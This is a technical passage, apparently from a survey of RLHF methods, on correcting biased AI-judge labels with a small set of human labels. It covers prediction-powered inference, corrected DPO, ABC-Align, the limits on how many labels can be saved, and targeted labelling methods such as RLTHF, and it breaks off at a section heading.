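The judge agrees with people on 306 of 400 pairs, or 76.5%, which is about as well as people agree with each other. But in the 94 disagreements, the judge chose the longer answer 72 times and people chose it 22 times, which gives z = (72 − 22)/√94 = 5.2. Across all 400 pairs, the judge chose the longer answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 55% for people. If the disagreements had split 47 to 47, the agreement rate would be the same but z would be zero.

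When a quarter of the labels disagree, about 340 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 65-to-35 split in the disagreements. Detecting a 60-to-40 split with the same probability takes about 770 pairs. A few hundred pairs can therefore reveal a strong bias but cannot rule out a mild one.

The developer can reuse the same labels to test for lists, citations, jargon, flattery and anything else a program can detect. With ten features, at least one is fairly likely to pass a threshold of 2 by chance, so about 2.8 is safer. Saito and colleagues also recommend plotting agreement against the difference in length, because a judge may treat slightly longer and much longer answers differently, and the two effects can cancel out in a single number. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so it helps to repeat the length test on pairs where neither answer has a list.

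If the disagreements are balanced on every feature, buying more AI labels is a reasonable next step. If they are lopsided, the developer can change the judge or its prompt, or use the human labels to correct the remaining AI labels. Reading the 94 disagreements is also worthwhile, because the test finds only the biases the developer thought to look for.

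## Correcting AI labels with a small set of human labels

A biased judge is still useful if the developer can measure its bias. In the hypothetical test on 400 pairs, the judge chose the longer answer 67.5% of the time and people chose it 55% of the time, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. Suppose the judge then labels 100,000 more pairs that no person has read and chooses the longer answer in 68% of them. Subtracting 12.5 points gives an estimate that people would have chosen the longer answer in 55.5% of those pairs.

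Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 to estimate averages and similar statistics, and called it *prediction-powered inference*. A training loss is also an average, so developers can correct it the same way.

### Subtracting the error from a loss

Let ẑ be the judge's label on a pair, z the human label, and ℓ(pair, label) the loss on that pair with that label. The developer has N pairs with only an AI label and n pairs with both labels, and minimises

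corrected loss = (1/N) Σ ℓ(pair, ẑ) − (1/n) Σ [ℓ(pair, ẑ) − ℓ(pair, z)]

The first sum runs over the N pairs and the second over the n pairs. To see why this is unbiased, write L_AI for the average loss over all possible pairs with AI labels, and L_human for the same average with human labels. The first part equals L_AI on average, and the second equals L_AI − L_human. Therefore

average corrected loss = L_AI − (L_AI − L_human) = L_human

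This holds whatever mistakes the judge makes, provided that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the same kind of pairs as the rest and that the judge has not learned from those human labels. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which applies the method to image generators, points out that a model fitted to the human labels will reproduce them, so the measured error shrinks towards zero and little correction remains. For the same reason, a developer who has rewritten the judge's prompt after reading its disagreements with people should collect fresh human labels for the correction.

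An unbiased correction can still be imprecise. In the example above, the estimate of 55.5% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 human labels alone. The 100,000 AI labels improved the estimate about as much as 50 more human labels would have. The correction is even less reliable for rare features. If an invented citation appears in 0.5% of pairs, a random sample of 400 contains two such pairs on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. In that case, any bias in the AI labels toward invented citations passes into the reward model uncorrected.

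The imprecision is easier to see in an equivalent form of the loss that Pham and colleagues derive, in which the first average includes all the pairs. Training on it amounts to ordinary training with altered labels. A pair without a human label keeps the judge's label, and a pair with both gets

ẑ + [(n + N)/n] · (z − ẑ)

If the judge and the human agree on a pair, its label stays the same. If they disagree, the correction multiplies the difference between their labels by the ratio of all pairs to human-labelled pairs. With 1,250 human-labelled pairs out of 5,000, the multiplier is 4, so a pair that the judge labelled 0 and a person labelled 1 gets a label of 4, and the reverse case gets −3. With 1,000 human labels out of 100,000, these labels become 100 and −99, and a few hundred disagreements can dominate the training. For a label of 4, the cross-entropy is −4 log p + 3 log(1 − p), which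 falls without limit as p approaches 1. A model that can memorise such a pair can keep lowering its loss long after it has stopped learning anything that generalises.

### A corrected DPO loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the correction with the DPO loss. They also allow for human labels from an older dataset, where other models wrote the answers. Each human-labelled pair then gets a weight:

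w = [π_AI(y₁|x) / π_H(y₁|x)] · [π_AI(y₂|x) / π_H(y₂|x)]

Here π_AI is the model that generated the answers in the AI-labelled set, and π_H is the model that generated the answers in the human-labelled set. If π_AI is three times as likely as π_H to generate each of the two answers in a pair, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 3 = 9. This gives more weight to pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones, so the weighted average estimates the judge's error on the AI-labelled set.

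These weights can become very large for long answers. A model that gives each of 200 tokens a 5% higher probability than another model does is about 17,000 times as likely to write the whole answer, so one or two pairs may outweigh all the others. If people label a random sample of the AI-labelled pairs, every weight equals 1. Xia and colleagues did this in their main DPO experiments, so those experiments don't test the weighting.

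They prove that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

(1/βε) · [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖]

Here v is the complexity of the set of possible policies, which plays much the same role as the number of parameters in earlier bounds. The term √(v/N) is the chance error from the AI labels, which is small when N is large. The term √(vν/n) is the chance error in the correction, where ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. The last term comes from errors in the estimated weights ŵ and is zero when the developer knows the true weights.

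If the judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, the human-label term becomes √(0.2v/n), which is what √(v/n) would be with five times as many human labels. The factor of five applies to one term of an upper bound, and the real reduction in human labels can be much smaller. In the 400-pair example, the 23.5% disagreement rate suggests a factor of 4.3, but the direct calculation gives 1.13. One reason is that the bound leaves out constants. The variance of a yes-or-no label is at most a quarter, so a disagreement rate of about a quarter already adds as much noise as the human labels contain.

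With a single human label per pair, the disagreement rate can't get very low either, since even two people disagree on 20–40% of pairs.

The bound assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward that some policy in the set can represent, and that the set is not too complex. The disagreement rate ν must also hold for each kind of pair and not just on average, so a judge that is usually right but unreliable on legal questions doesn't meet this condition. The number ε is a lower limit on both the weights and the reference model's probability for any answer. For text this limit is tiny, because even a model that gives every token a probability of one half has only about a 10⁻⁶⁰ chance of writing a particular 200-token answer. The bound therefore shows how the error changes with N, n and ν, but it isn't useful for calculating the error's size. The bound also grows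 as the KL penalty's strength β falls, since a weaker penalty lets the policy react more to small errors in the reward.

### Protection when one estimate is wrong

The second method of Xia and colleagues does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. It builds on *identity preference optimisation*, which trains the policy to maximise its win rate against the reference model, minus a KL penalty. At each step, both models generate new answers, and the judge estimates how often the policy's answers would win. The developer then subtracts from this estimate the judge's error, measured on the human-labelled pairs and weighted to represent comparisons between the two models.

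The method needs the judge's estimate of people's preferences and an estimate of how likely the old model was to write each human-labelled answer, which determines the weights. It works if either estimate is right, a property called *double robustness*. If the weights are right, the correction measures the judge's error properly, however large it is. If the judge's probabilities are right, the judge and people differ only by chance, and those differences average out to zero under any weights. The error bound depends on the product of the two relative errors, so errors of 20% and 10% contribute about 2%. The method loses this protection if both estimates are badly wrong.

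Xia and colleagues also prove that this estimate of the win rate has the lowest possible variance when AI labels vastly outnumber human ones. The proof assumes that the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow, which fails if the judge has a fixed bias toward long answers. The old human-labelled answers must also overlap with the policy's current answers, which becomes less likely as training proceeds. The method is slower than corrected DPO because it needs new answers and new verdicts throughout training.

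### Flipped labels and real judges

In the sentiment test, Xia and colleagues trained a language model with 125 million parameters to write positive film reviews. GPT-4o-mini chose the better of two reviews, and its choices stood in for human labels. They flipped 40% of these choices at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the original choice on a random fifth of the pairs. The uncorrected policy was trained on all the labels as if equally reliable. A sentiment classifier compared each policy's reviews with those of the starting model.

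The table shows this test and three others. For summaries and dialogue, the true labels came from people, and GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' answers with reference answers. The last row has no random flips. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was the judge in that test, and the much larger Qwen3-30B provided labels in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

| Test | Uncorrected DPO | Corrected DPO | All true labels | Share of the gap closed |
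|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, real weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The tests with randomly flipped labels do not cover systematic error, and Chowdhury and colleagues' loss already corrects random flips without human labels if the flip rate is known. The weak judge is a better test, and the correction closed less of the gap there. It closed 53% at a higher sampling temperature, which makes the answers more varied.

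None of these comparisons includes a policy trained only on the one-fifth of pairs that have true labels. They show that correcting the AI labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected, but not that adding corrected AI labels is better than using the true labels alone.

The doubly robust method did less well with a real judge. On summaries, with Qwen3-30B as the judge and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b standing in for people, it raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, while training on all the true labels gave 84.3%. A variant that gives the human labels extra weight reached 82.4%. The judge agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 78% of pairs, which is closer to what a developer with a decent judge would see. The small gain suggests that a method with the lowest variance in theory can lose much of its advantage in training.

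### The same correction for images

Pham and colleagues do include the missing comparison. They fine-tuned two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on 5,000 pairs of images. People had labelled all the pairs, but the researchers kept only a quarter of those labels and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, label the rest. These are the average scores from PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices between images:

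| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

On the older generator, adding uncorrected AI labels gave slightly worse results than leaving them out. With the correction, both generators scored about as well as with four times as many human labels.

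On the older generator, the judge's accuracy made surprisingly little difference to the corrected score. Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, while CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions, agreed on only about 50%, which is chance. With CLIP as the judge, the corrected score was 21.90, almost the same as with Qwen. A judge that performs at chance can add little information about people's preferences, so the improvement over human labels alone probably has another cause. It could come from the fourfold multiplier on the human labels, or differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could be noise. On SDXL, correcting CLIP's labels gave 22.57, the same as using human labels alone, which is more in line with CLIP's low accuracy.

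Pham and colleagues also held the number of human labels at about 1,200 and increased the number of AI labels from 3,000 to 98,000. Without correction, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, so the extra AI labels no longer lowered the score but brought no lasting gain.

### Why more AI labels stop helping

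The developer can apply only part of the correction and still have an unbiased loss. One way to write the whole family of such methods is

human loss + λ · [AI loss on the N pairs − AI loss on the n pairs]

The bracketed term is the difference between two estimates of the same quantity, so it averages zero, and any λ gives the right answer on average. Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 applies the full correction. The best value depends on how strongly the two kinds of label are correlated. In the 400-pair example it is 0.56, which lowers the standard error from 2.3 to 2.1 points and gives the precision of about 560 human labels instead of 400.

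No choice of λ and no number of AI labels can do better than this. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that every method in this family has a variance of at least S/n, where

S = σ² − C²/σ_f²

For training, these quantities describe *gradients*, the parameter changes computed from the loss. σ² is the variance of the gradient from one human-labelled pair, σ_f² is the variance with an AI label, and C is the covariance of the two gradients on the same pair. S is the part of the human gradient's variance that can't be predicted from the AI gradient. More AI labels give a better estimate of the judge's average verdict, but no information about S. In the 400-pair example, σ² is 0.248 and S is 0.178.

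Chance variation in human labels limits unbiased correction even when the judge is excellent. Suppose a judge reports exactly the share of people who prefer each answer. Its labels need no correction, but individual human labels still differ from its probabilities by chance, and an unbiased method subtracts these differences as if they were the judge's errors. Dorner and colleagues proved a related limit in 2025. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, unbiased correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

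### Accepting some bias

Frankel and colleagues get below the floor by giving up unbiasedness. Their method, ABC-Align, forms each training step from three gradients:

a · (human labels) + b · (AI labels on the N pairs) + (1 − a − b) · (AI labels on the n pairs)

With a = 1, this is the unbiased family, and b is λ. With a = 0 and b = 1, the developer trains on the judge's labels alone. In between, the step has a bias of (1 − a)B, where B is the size of the difference between the average gradient with AI labels and the average gradient with human labels. When N is very large and b has its best value, the expected squared error of a step is

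(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n

Raising a reduces the judge's bias but lets in more of the noise from the human labels. The error is lowest at

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here n is the number of human-labelled pairs in one training batch. With S = 1 and n = 100, S/n is 0.01. A judge with a bias of 0.05 then has a = 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2, and a judge with a bias of 0.3 has a = 0.09/0.10 = 0.9. The table gives the squared error of one step.

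| Judge's bias B | Weight a | AI labels only | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Accepting some bias cuts the error to a fifth of the unbiased method's error when the AI judge is good, but makes little difference when the judge is poor. In that case, the formula gives nearly all the weight to the human labels.

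The table covers a single step, and the comparison can change over many. With B = 0.05 and a = 0.2, the biased method keeps a bias of 0.04 at each step. The unbiased method has a typical error of 0.1 per step, but its average error falls to 0.01 over 100 steps with fresh human labels, which would make it the more accurate of the two. That takes 10,000 human labels. A developer with only a few hundred has to reuse them, and their chance errors recur in each pass, so accepting some bias makes more sense. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge the lasting bias and describe a variant in which it shrinks to zero as training continues.

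The developer doesn't know B or S in advance, so the method starts from human labels alone and adjusts a and b during training. At each step it splits the human-labelled batch in half and compares the gradients of the two halves. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so the comparison helps to separate the judge's bias from chance variation. When AI labels are plentiful, the method adds little computation, because it only has to compute gradients for the human-labelled pairs a second time with the judge's labels.

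### Results with a biased judge

Frankel and colleagues first tested the method on reward models. They trained only the final, score-producing layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using about 78,000 preference pairs from a public Skywork dataset. When 1% of the pairs had true labels and 20% of the remaining labels were randomly flipped, the model trained with ABC-Align picked the preferred answer in 77% of held-out pairs. Accuracy was 70% with an unbiased method that adjusts λ during training, and 64% with training on the true labels alone.

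The comparison somewhat overstates ABC-Align's advantage, because the unbiased method's automatic tuning set λ poorly. In one setting, with 5% true labels and 10% flips, the unbiased method reached about 64%, but it would have reached 67% with λ fixed at 0.6. The best fixed mixture with some bias reached 69%. Accepting bias therefore added about 2 points in that setting, and the rest of ABC-Align's lead came from better tuning.

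To test systematic errors, the researchers replaced the flips with labels from other reward models. The Llama judge disagreed with people mostly on particular styles, such as wordy or heavily formatted answers. True labels covered 5% of the pairs, about 3,900.

| Judge | Judge's agreement | True labels only | Mixed, uncorrected | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
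| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Mixing in the judge's labels without correction was worse than using the true labels alone once the judge's agreement fell to 66%. Both correction methods avoided this, and ABC-Align was ahead in every row by 3 to 7 points. This is the best evidence so far that correction works when a judge's errors depend on the style of the answers.

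The Llama judge agreed with the true labels on 82% of held-out pairs, while the best reward model trained with its help got 76%, so the developer would have done better to use the judge itself as the reward model. The untrained scoring layer performs at chance, and the unbiased method gained nothing from it, as expected, but ABC-Align gained 5 points. The meaningless labels may have reduced overfitting by discouraging extreme scores, or the gain may partly reflect variation between runs. Either way, some of ABC-Align's advantage in the other rows may not come from the judge's knowledge of what people prefer.

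In a DPO experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the true labels and randomly flipped 10% of the labels on the remaining pairs. With true labels on 5% of the pairs, the policy's implied reward ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the unbiased method, 67% for uncorrected mixing and 64% for training on the true labels alone. Training on the true labels alone reached only 68% even when they covered 30% of the pairs. The researchers did not measure the quality of the answers the policies generated.

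The reinforcement-learning test used school mathematics problems, with a program that checks final answers in place of human labels. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each was rewarded relative to the average of the eight. The program graded 5% to 30% of the problems, and a less reliable reward model graded the rest. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems when the program graded 5% and 75.2% when it graded 30%, 1.5 to 2 points more than the unbiased method.

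In this setting, the developer has to compute the relative rewards separately for the checker and the reward model, then combine the gradients. Averaging the raw rewards first gives a different gradient, to which the bias formula doesn't apply. The policy's answers change as it learns, so the researchers re-estimated the best a and b from each batch. Because the same batch also supplies the gradients, their error formula holds only approximately for the steps the policy takes.

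### When a biased substitute still reduces the human labels needed

The corrections so far subtract the judge's average error. A judge that gives wrong answers can still help by showing which questions should get the same answer. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, use two doctors as an example. Two young patients come in with morning headaches, which they describe in different words. A student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers for both. An experienced doctor knows that morning headaches can be a sign of a tumour and orders a blood test for both. The student doctor is wrong each time but has put the two patients in the same group. Someone who has learned these groups from thousands of the student doctor's decisions needs only a few of the experienced doctor's to learn the right treatment for each group.

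Zhu, de Souza and colleagues prove that this works under four conditions on two policies, the one optimal for the substitute's preferences (the "proxy") and the one optimal for the expert's.

1. The proxy policy treats two prompts alike exactly when the expert policy does. Each may give its own answers, but they sort the prompts into the same groups.
2. Every pattern of answers in the expert policy also occurs somewhere in the proxy policy. The student doctor must be able to order a blood test, even if only for the wrong patients.
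3. A fairly short list of D numbers can describe the patterns of answers. This is plausible for medical advice, which is a tiny part of all possible text.
4. Prompts that the proxy policy treats almost alike also get similar treatment from the expert policy. A student who prescribes doses close to the right ones meets this condition.

Under these conditions, inserting a small *adapter* into the proxy policy produces the expert policy. The adapter is a function that turns each of the proxy's internal descriptions of a prompt into the right one. Developers would train the full model on the plentiful proxy labels, freeze it and fit only the adapter to the expert labels. The number of expert labels that guarantees a given accuracy grows exponentially with D. Without the proxy, it grows exponentially with D′, the much larger number of values in a general description of a prompt. If each extra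 dimension multiplied the number of labels by ten, with D′ = 20 and D = 5, using the proxy would reduce it from 10²⁰ to 10⁵.

Those figures only illustrate the scaling. The theorems give upper bounds on the number of labels needed, so learning without the proxy may take far fewer labels than the bound. The proof also assumes that the developer has enough proxy data to have learned the shared parts exactly. The 2024 version of the paper has no experiments.

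A substitute can easily break the conditions. For example, if the student doctor prescribes painkillers for every headache, whatever the time of day, but the experienced doctor treats morning headaches differently, their groups no longer match. An adapter gets the same description for both kinds of patient, so it has to treat them the same way. More of the student's decisions can't help, because they don't distinguish the two kinds of patient. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues expect the same problem with crowdworkers who have no medical training, and expect deliberately misleading raters to violate the fourth condition.

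Whether a few expert labels can correct an AI judge depends on the kind of error it makes. A judge that prefers long answers may still recognise which medical questions call for the same advice, in which case a few labels could be enough to correct the preference. They are less likely to be enough if the judge can't tell a dangerous symptom from a harmless one, because its labels don't reflect that distinction. The judge's agreement rate doesn't show which problem it has. A developer can test for the second problem by collecting questions that experts would answer differently because of one specific detail, such as the time of day a headache appears, and checking whether the judge's preferred answers also change.

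## How many human labels can be saved, and which ones to buy

AI labels cost almost nothing, but an unbiased correction gets only a limited saving from them, however many the developer buys. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the limit for a simple task, estimating a model's average score. The score might be the share of its answers that people find safe, or the share of comparisons it wins. People score n randomly chosen answers as 1 or 0, and the judge scores those answers and many others. With unlimited AI labels, the best unbiased estimate is as precise as one from

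1/(1 − ρ²)

times as many human labels without a judge. Here ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. It is 1 if they always match and 0 if the AI label doesn't help to predict the human one.

Suppose people accept half of the answers, the judge also accepts half, and they agree on 85%. Both then accept 42.5% of the answers, compared with 25% if their verdicts were unrelated. The difference, 0.175, is the covariance. Dividing it by 0.25, the variance of a balanced yes-or-no label, gives ρ = 0.7. The factor is 1/(1 − 0.49) = 1.96, so 400 human labels do the work of 784. In balanced cases like this one, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one:

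| Agreement | ρ | Factor | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.19 | 840 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.56 | 640 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.26 | 190 |

A judge with 75% agreement saves a quarter of the human labels. Most of the saving comes from the first few AI labels. If n pairs have both human and AI labels and N additional pairs have only AI labels, ρ² in the formula becomes ρ² · N/(N + n). At 85% agreement, nine additional AI labels for every human label already give a factor of 1.79.

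On a yes-or-no task, no unbiased correction has lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. Three numbers fully describe such a task: how often people accept an answer, how often the judge accepts the good answers, and how often it rejects the bad ones. Dorner and colleagues used these numbers to compute the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, and found that it equals the variance of prediction-powered inference with the best λ.

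Averaging several judges can raise ρ, but *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that a large panel can be worth only a few independent votes if the judges share errors. By the standard formula for correlated votes, if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.3, 32 judges are worth 32/(1 + 31 × 0.3), or about three independent judges.

### When the model is as good as the judge

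Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can't replace most human labels when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even though the table suggests that a good enough judge could. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score, then ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most two. On yes-or-no questions, this condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model. The 85% example doesn't meet the condition because the model's score there is only 50%, and its factor would exceed two at 86% agreement.

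For example, suppose a model gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and the judge is wrong about 10 of the 100. The judge is most useful if all 10 errors are good answers that it rejects. The 80 answers it accepts are then all good, and the 20 it rejects are half good and half bad, which only a person can sort out. This leaves 56% of the original variance, which reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1.8. The factor approaches two as the model's score and the judge's agreement rate approach 100%. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would also be wrong about 10, but its labels would contain no information.

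The proof shows that no other pattern of errors gives a higher ρ². For a given score and agreement rate, ρ² depends only on the share of bad answers that the judge rejects, and it is largest when the judge rejects either none or all of them. It is at most 1/9 if the judge rejects none and below 1/2 if the judge rejects all.

The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the factor can be at most four. The factor can also be much lower than two. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, the model is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge then makes every mistake the model makes, so it catches none of them, and the factor is at most 1.125.

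Dorner and colleagues also calculated the factor from real verdicts. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, they replaced the answer key with the judge's answers. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It did not reach two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was the judge and experts gave the true verdicts, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never passed it.

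Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge on MMLU, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. It stayed below two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. A current judge would probably do better on those old models, but a developer usually needs to measure its newest model.

The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A judge that can test a program by running it may be far more reliable than the model that wrote it, and the factor can then be much larger.

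### High agreement can still rank models wrongly

Developers often want to know which of two models is better, and a judge with high agreement can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gives the same answers but corrects some of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 85%. Model B corrects more of them and scores 90%. Measured against the judge's answers, A scores 95% and B scores 90%, because every correction counts as a mistake.

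Dorner and colleagues produced a similar effect with GPT-4, which answers 84% of MMLU questions correctly. When they used it to judge Claude Sonnet and several artificial versions of Claude with some wrong answers corrected, the ranking was badly distorted. Llama-3-70B, with 79% accuracy, also ranked the ten best real models in the wrong order.

At an agreement rate of 85%, the judge can overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15, so a true gap of up to 30 points can disappear or reverse. Leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the right order for two models 2 points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on both. The ranking can still be right without such a guarantee. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was correct only 60% of the time but made its errors at random, its MMLU ranking nearly matched the true one.

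High agreement between a judge and human labels doesn't guarantee that the judge will save any labels. Suppose a model scores 95% on human labels and the judge accepts a random 95% of its answers. The judge then agrees with the human labels 90.5% of the time, and its average is exactly right. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the labels (ρ is zero), so the factor is one and the judge saves no labels. The developer can't know that the average is right without human labels, and checking it takes as many as measuring the score directly.

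### What carries over to training a reward model

Part of the result for estimating an average score also applies to training a reward model. The variance floor for unbiased training gradients, σ² − C²/σ_f², equals σ²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between the gradients from human labels and those from AI labels. AI labels can therefore reduce the variance of an unbiased training gradient by at most the same factor, 1/(1 − ρ²).

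The theorem's limit of two does not apply to preference pairs. When the answers are shown in random order, people choose the first one half the time, so the "score" is 50% and any judge better than chance violates the theorem's condition. Disagreement between people still limits the saving in human labels. If the answers in a typical pair differ by 1 to 2 points of reward, one person picks the better answer 73–88% of the time. Even a judge that always picked the better answer would agree with that person only that often, which limits the saving to a factor between 1.3 and 2.4 for a balanced measurement, such as how often people choose the longer answer.

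The saving can shrink further during training. The gradient from a pair depends on the difference between the label and the reward model's predicted probability. Early on, when the predictions are near 50%, the human and AI gradients point the same way whenever the labels match. Once the reward model has learned the preferences that people and the judge share, only the labels' deviations from its predictions remain. If those deviations are independent random noise, their correlation ρ falls to zero and the AI labels no longer reduce the number of human labels needed.

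The Cramér–Rao bound covers only unbiased estimates, so a method that accepts some bias, such as Frankel and colleagues' ABC-Align, can beat the limit. The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample of pairs, so the developer can try to save more labels by choosing which pairs people see.

### Sending people the pairs the judge gets wrong

A human label is worth most where the judge is likely to be wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) proves that the cheapest way to estimate an average is to send each item to a person with probability proportional to the judge's typical error on that item. Items whose typical error is above a threshold always go to a person. The developer divides each measured error by the probability of choosing that item, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

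The gain over choosing pairs at random can be modest. Suppose the judge is 95% confident in its verdicts on half the pairs and 60% confident on the rest, and is right that often. Its expected squared error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048 on the first half and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 on the second. The best allocation has people label pairs from the second half about 2.2 times as often, which saves 13% of the human labels compared with random choice. If the judge were right 99% of the time on the easier half, the saving would be 30%.

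Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,073 comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The expensive labels were majorities of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap ones came from a small fine-tuned Gemma model, so the test used no human labels. The method needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate GPT-4's win rate to within a typical error of 5 percentage points. Choosing items at random, at the best fixed rate, did nearly as well. Knowing the cheap rater's true errors would often have saved considerably more, so poor estimates of its uncertainty partly limited the savings.

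*Routing* takes the same idea further by giving each item only one source of labels. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends easy items to a fast language model, harder ones to a slow reasoning model and the hardest to human experts. It calibrates the two thresholds between these groups so that the average labelling error stays under a chosen limit with high probability. This cut the cost by 78.5% on general labelling benchmarks. Limiting the average error is not enough for a reward model, because most of the permitted errors could still favour longer answers.

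### Targeted correction with a reward model

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the judge's mistakes. Their method works in rounds:

1. A judge such as GPT-4o labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on the labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. The developer subtracts the labelled loser's score from the winner's and sorts the pairs by this gap. A large gap means that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data.
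3. The developer reverses the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with large gaps, leaving out many of the doubtful ones. The next round starts from step 2.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's human-labelled conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label everything. With human labels on 6% of the conversations, about 9,700 pairs, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%, about 6,500 pairs. They then trained policies with DPO, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the answers with those of the starting model:

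| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The figure of 6–7% is probably too optimistic because RLTHF altered the human labels before using them. It trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions, which was 25% of the conversations and 20% of the summaries. This was meant to correct the many mistakes in the public datasets, which the method would confuse with hard pairs. But it also meant that each label RLTHF counted as bought contained information from the whole human dataset, and it removed much of the usual disagreement between people. A developer buying 9,700 new labels would get one person's verdict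 on each of the hardest pairs, where people are likely to disagree most.

The comparison with random selection also overstates the benefit of choosing which pairs humans label. The random baseline only replaced some AI labels with human ones, while the full method also used repetition and filtering. When Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues removed those two steps from their method, five rounds of targeted labels raised accuracy on conversations only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. On summaries, accuracy was 76.0% without the two steps and 83.7% with them. Targeting alone did little because a few thousand corrections have little effect among many more AI labels that contain the same mistakes. The experiments do not show how well random human labels would do with the same repetition and filtering.

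The quality of the first judge mattered less. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on conversations and 5.6 points behind on summaries, but after people had labelled 10% of the pairs, the differences were at most 0.4 points. Collecting the human labels over several rounds gained up to 4.2 points over collecting them all at once. The researchers suggest that two batches are enough, since each batch adds computing time and another wait for the annotators.

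RLTHF can miss a systematic error. If the judge always favours longer answers, the reward model learns to do the same and gives those pairs large reward gaps, so they look safe and people rarely check them. As a partial safeguard, people review a small sample of the safest-looking pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. For the conversations, that is at most 161 pairs, enough to reveal a judge that is applying the wrong criteria but not one with a mild bias. A developer should still set aside some human labels for pairs chosen at random.

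### Reusing each human label

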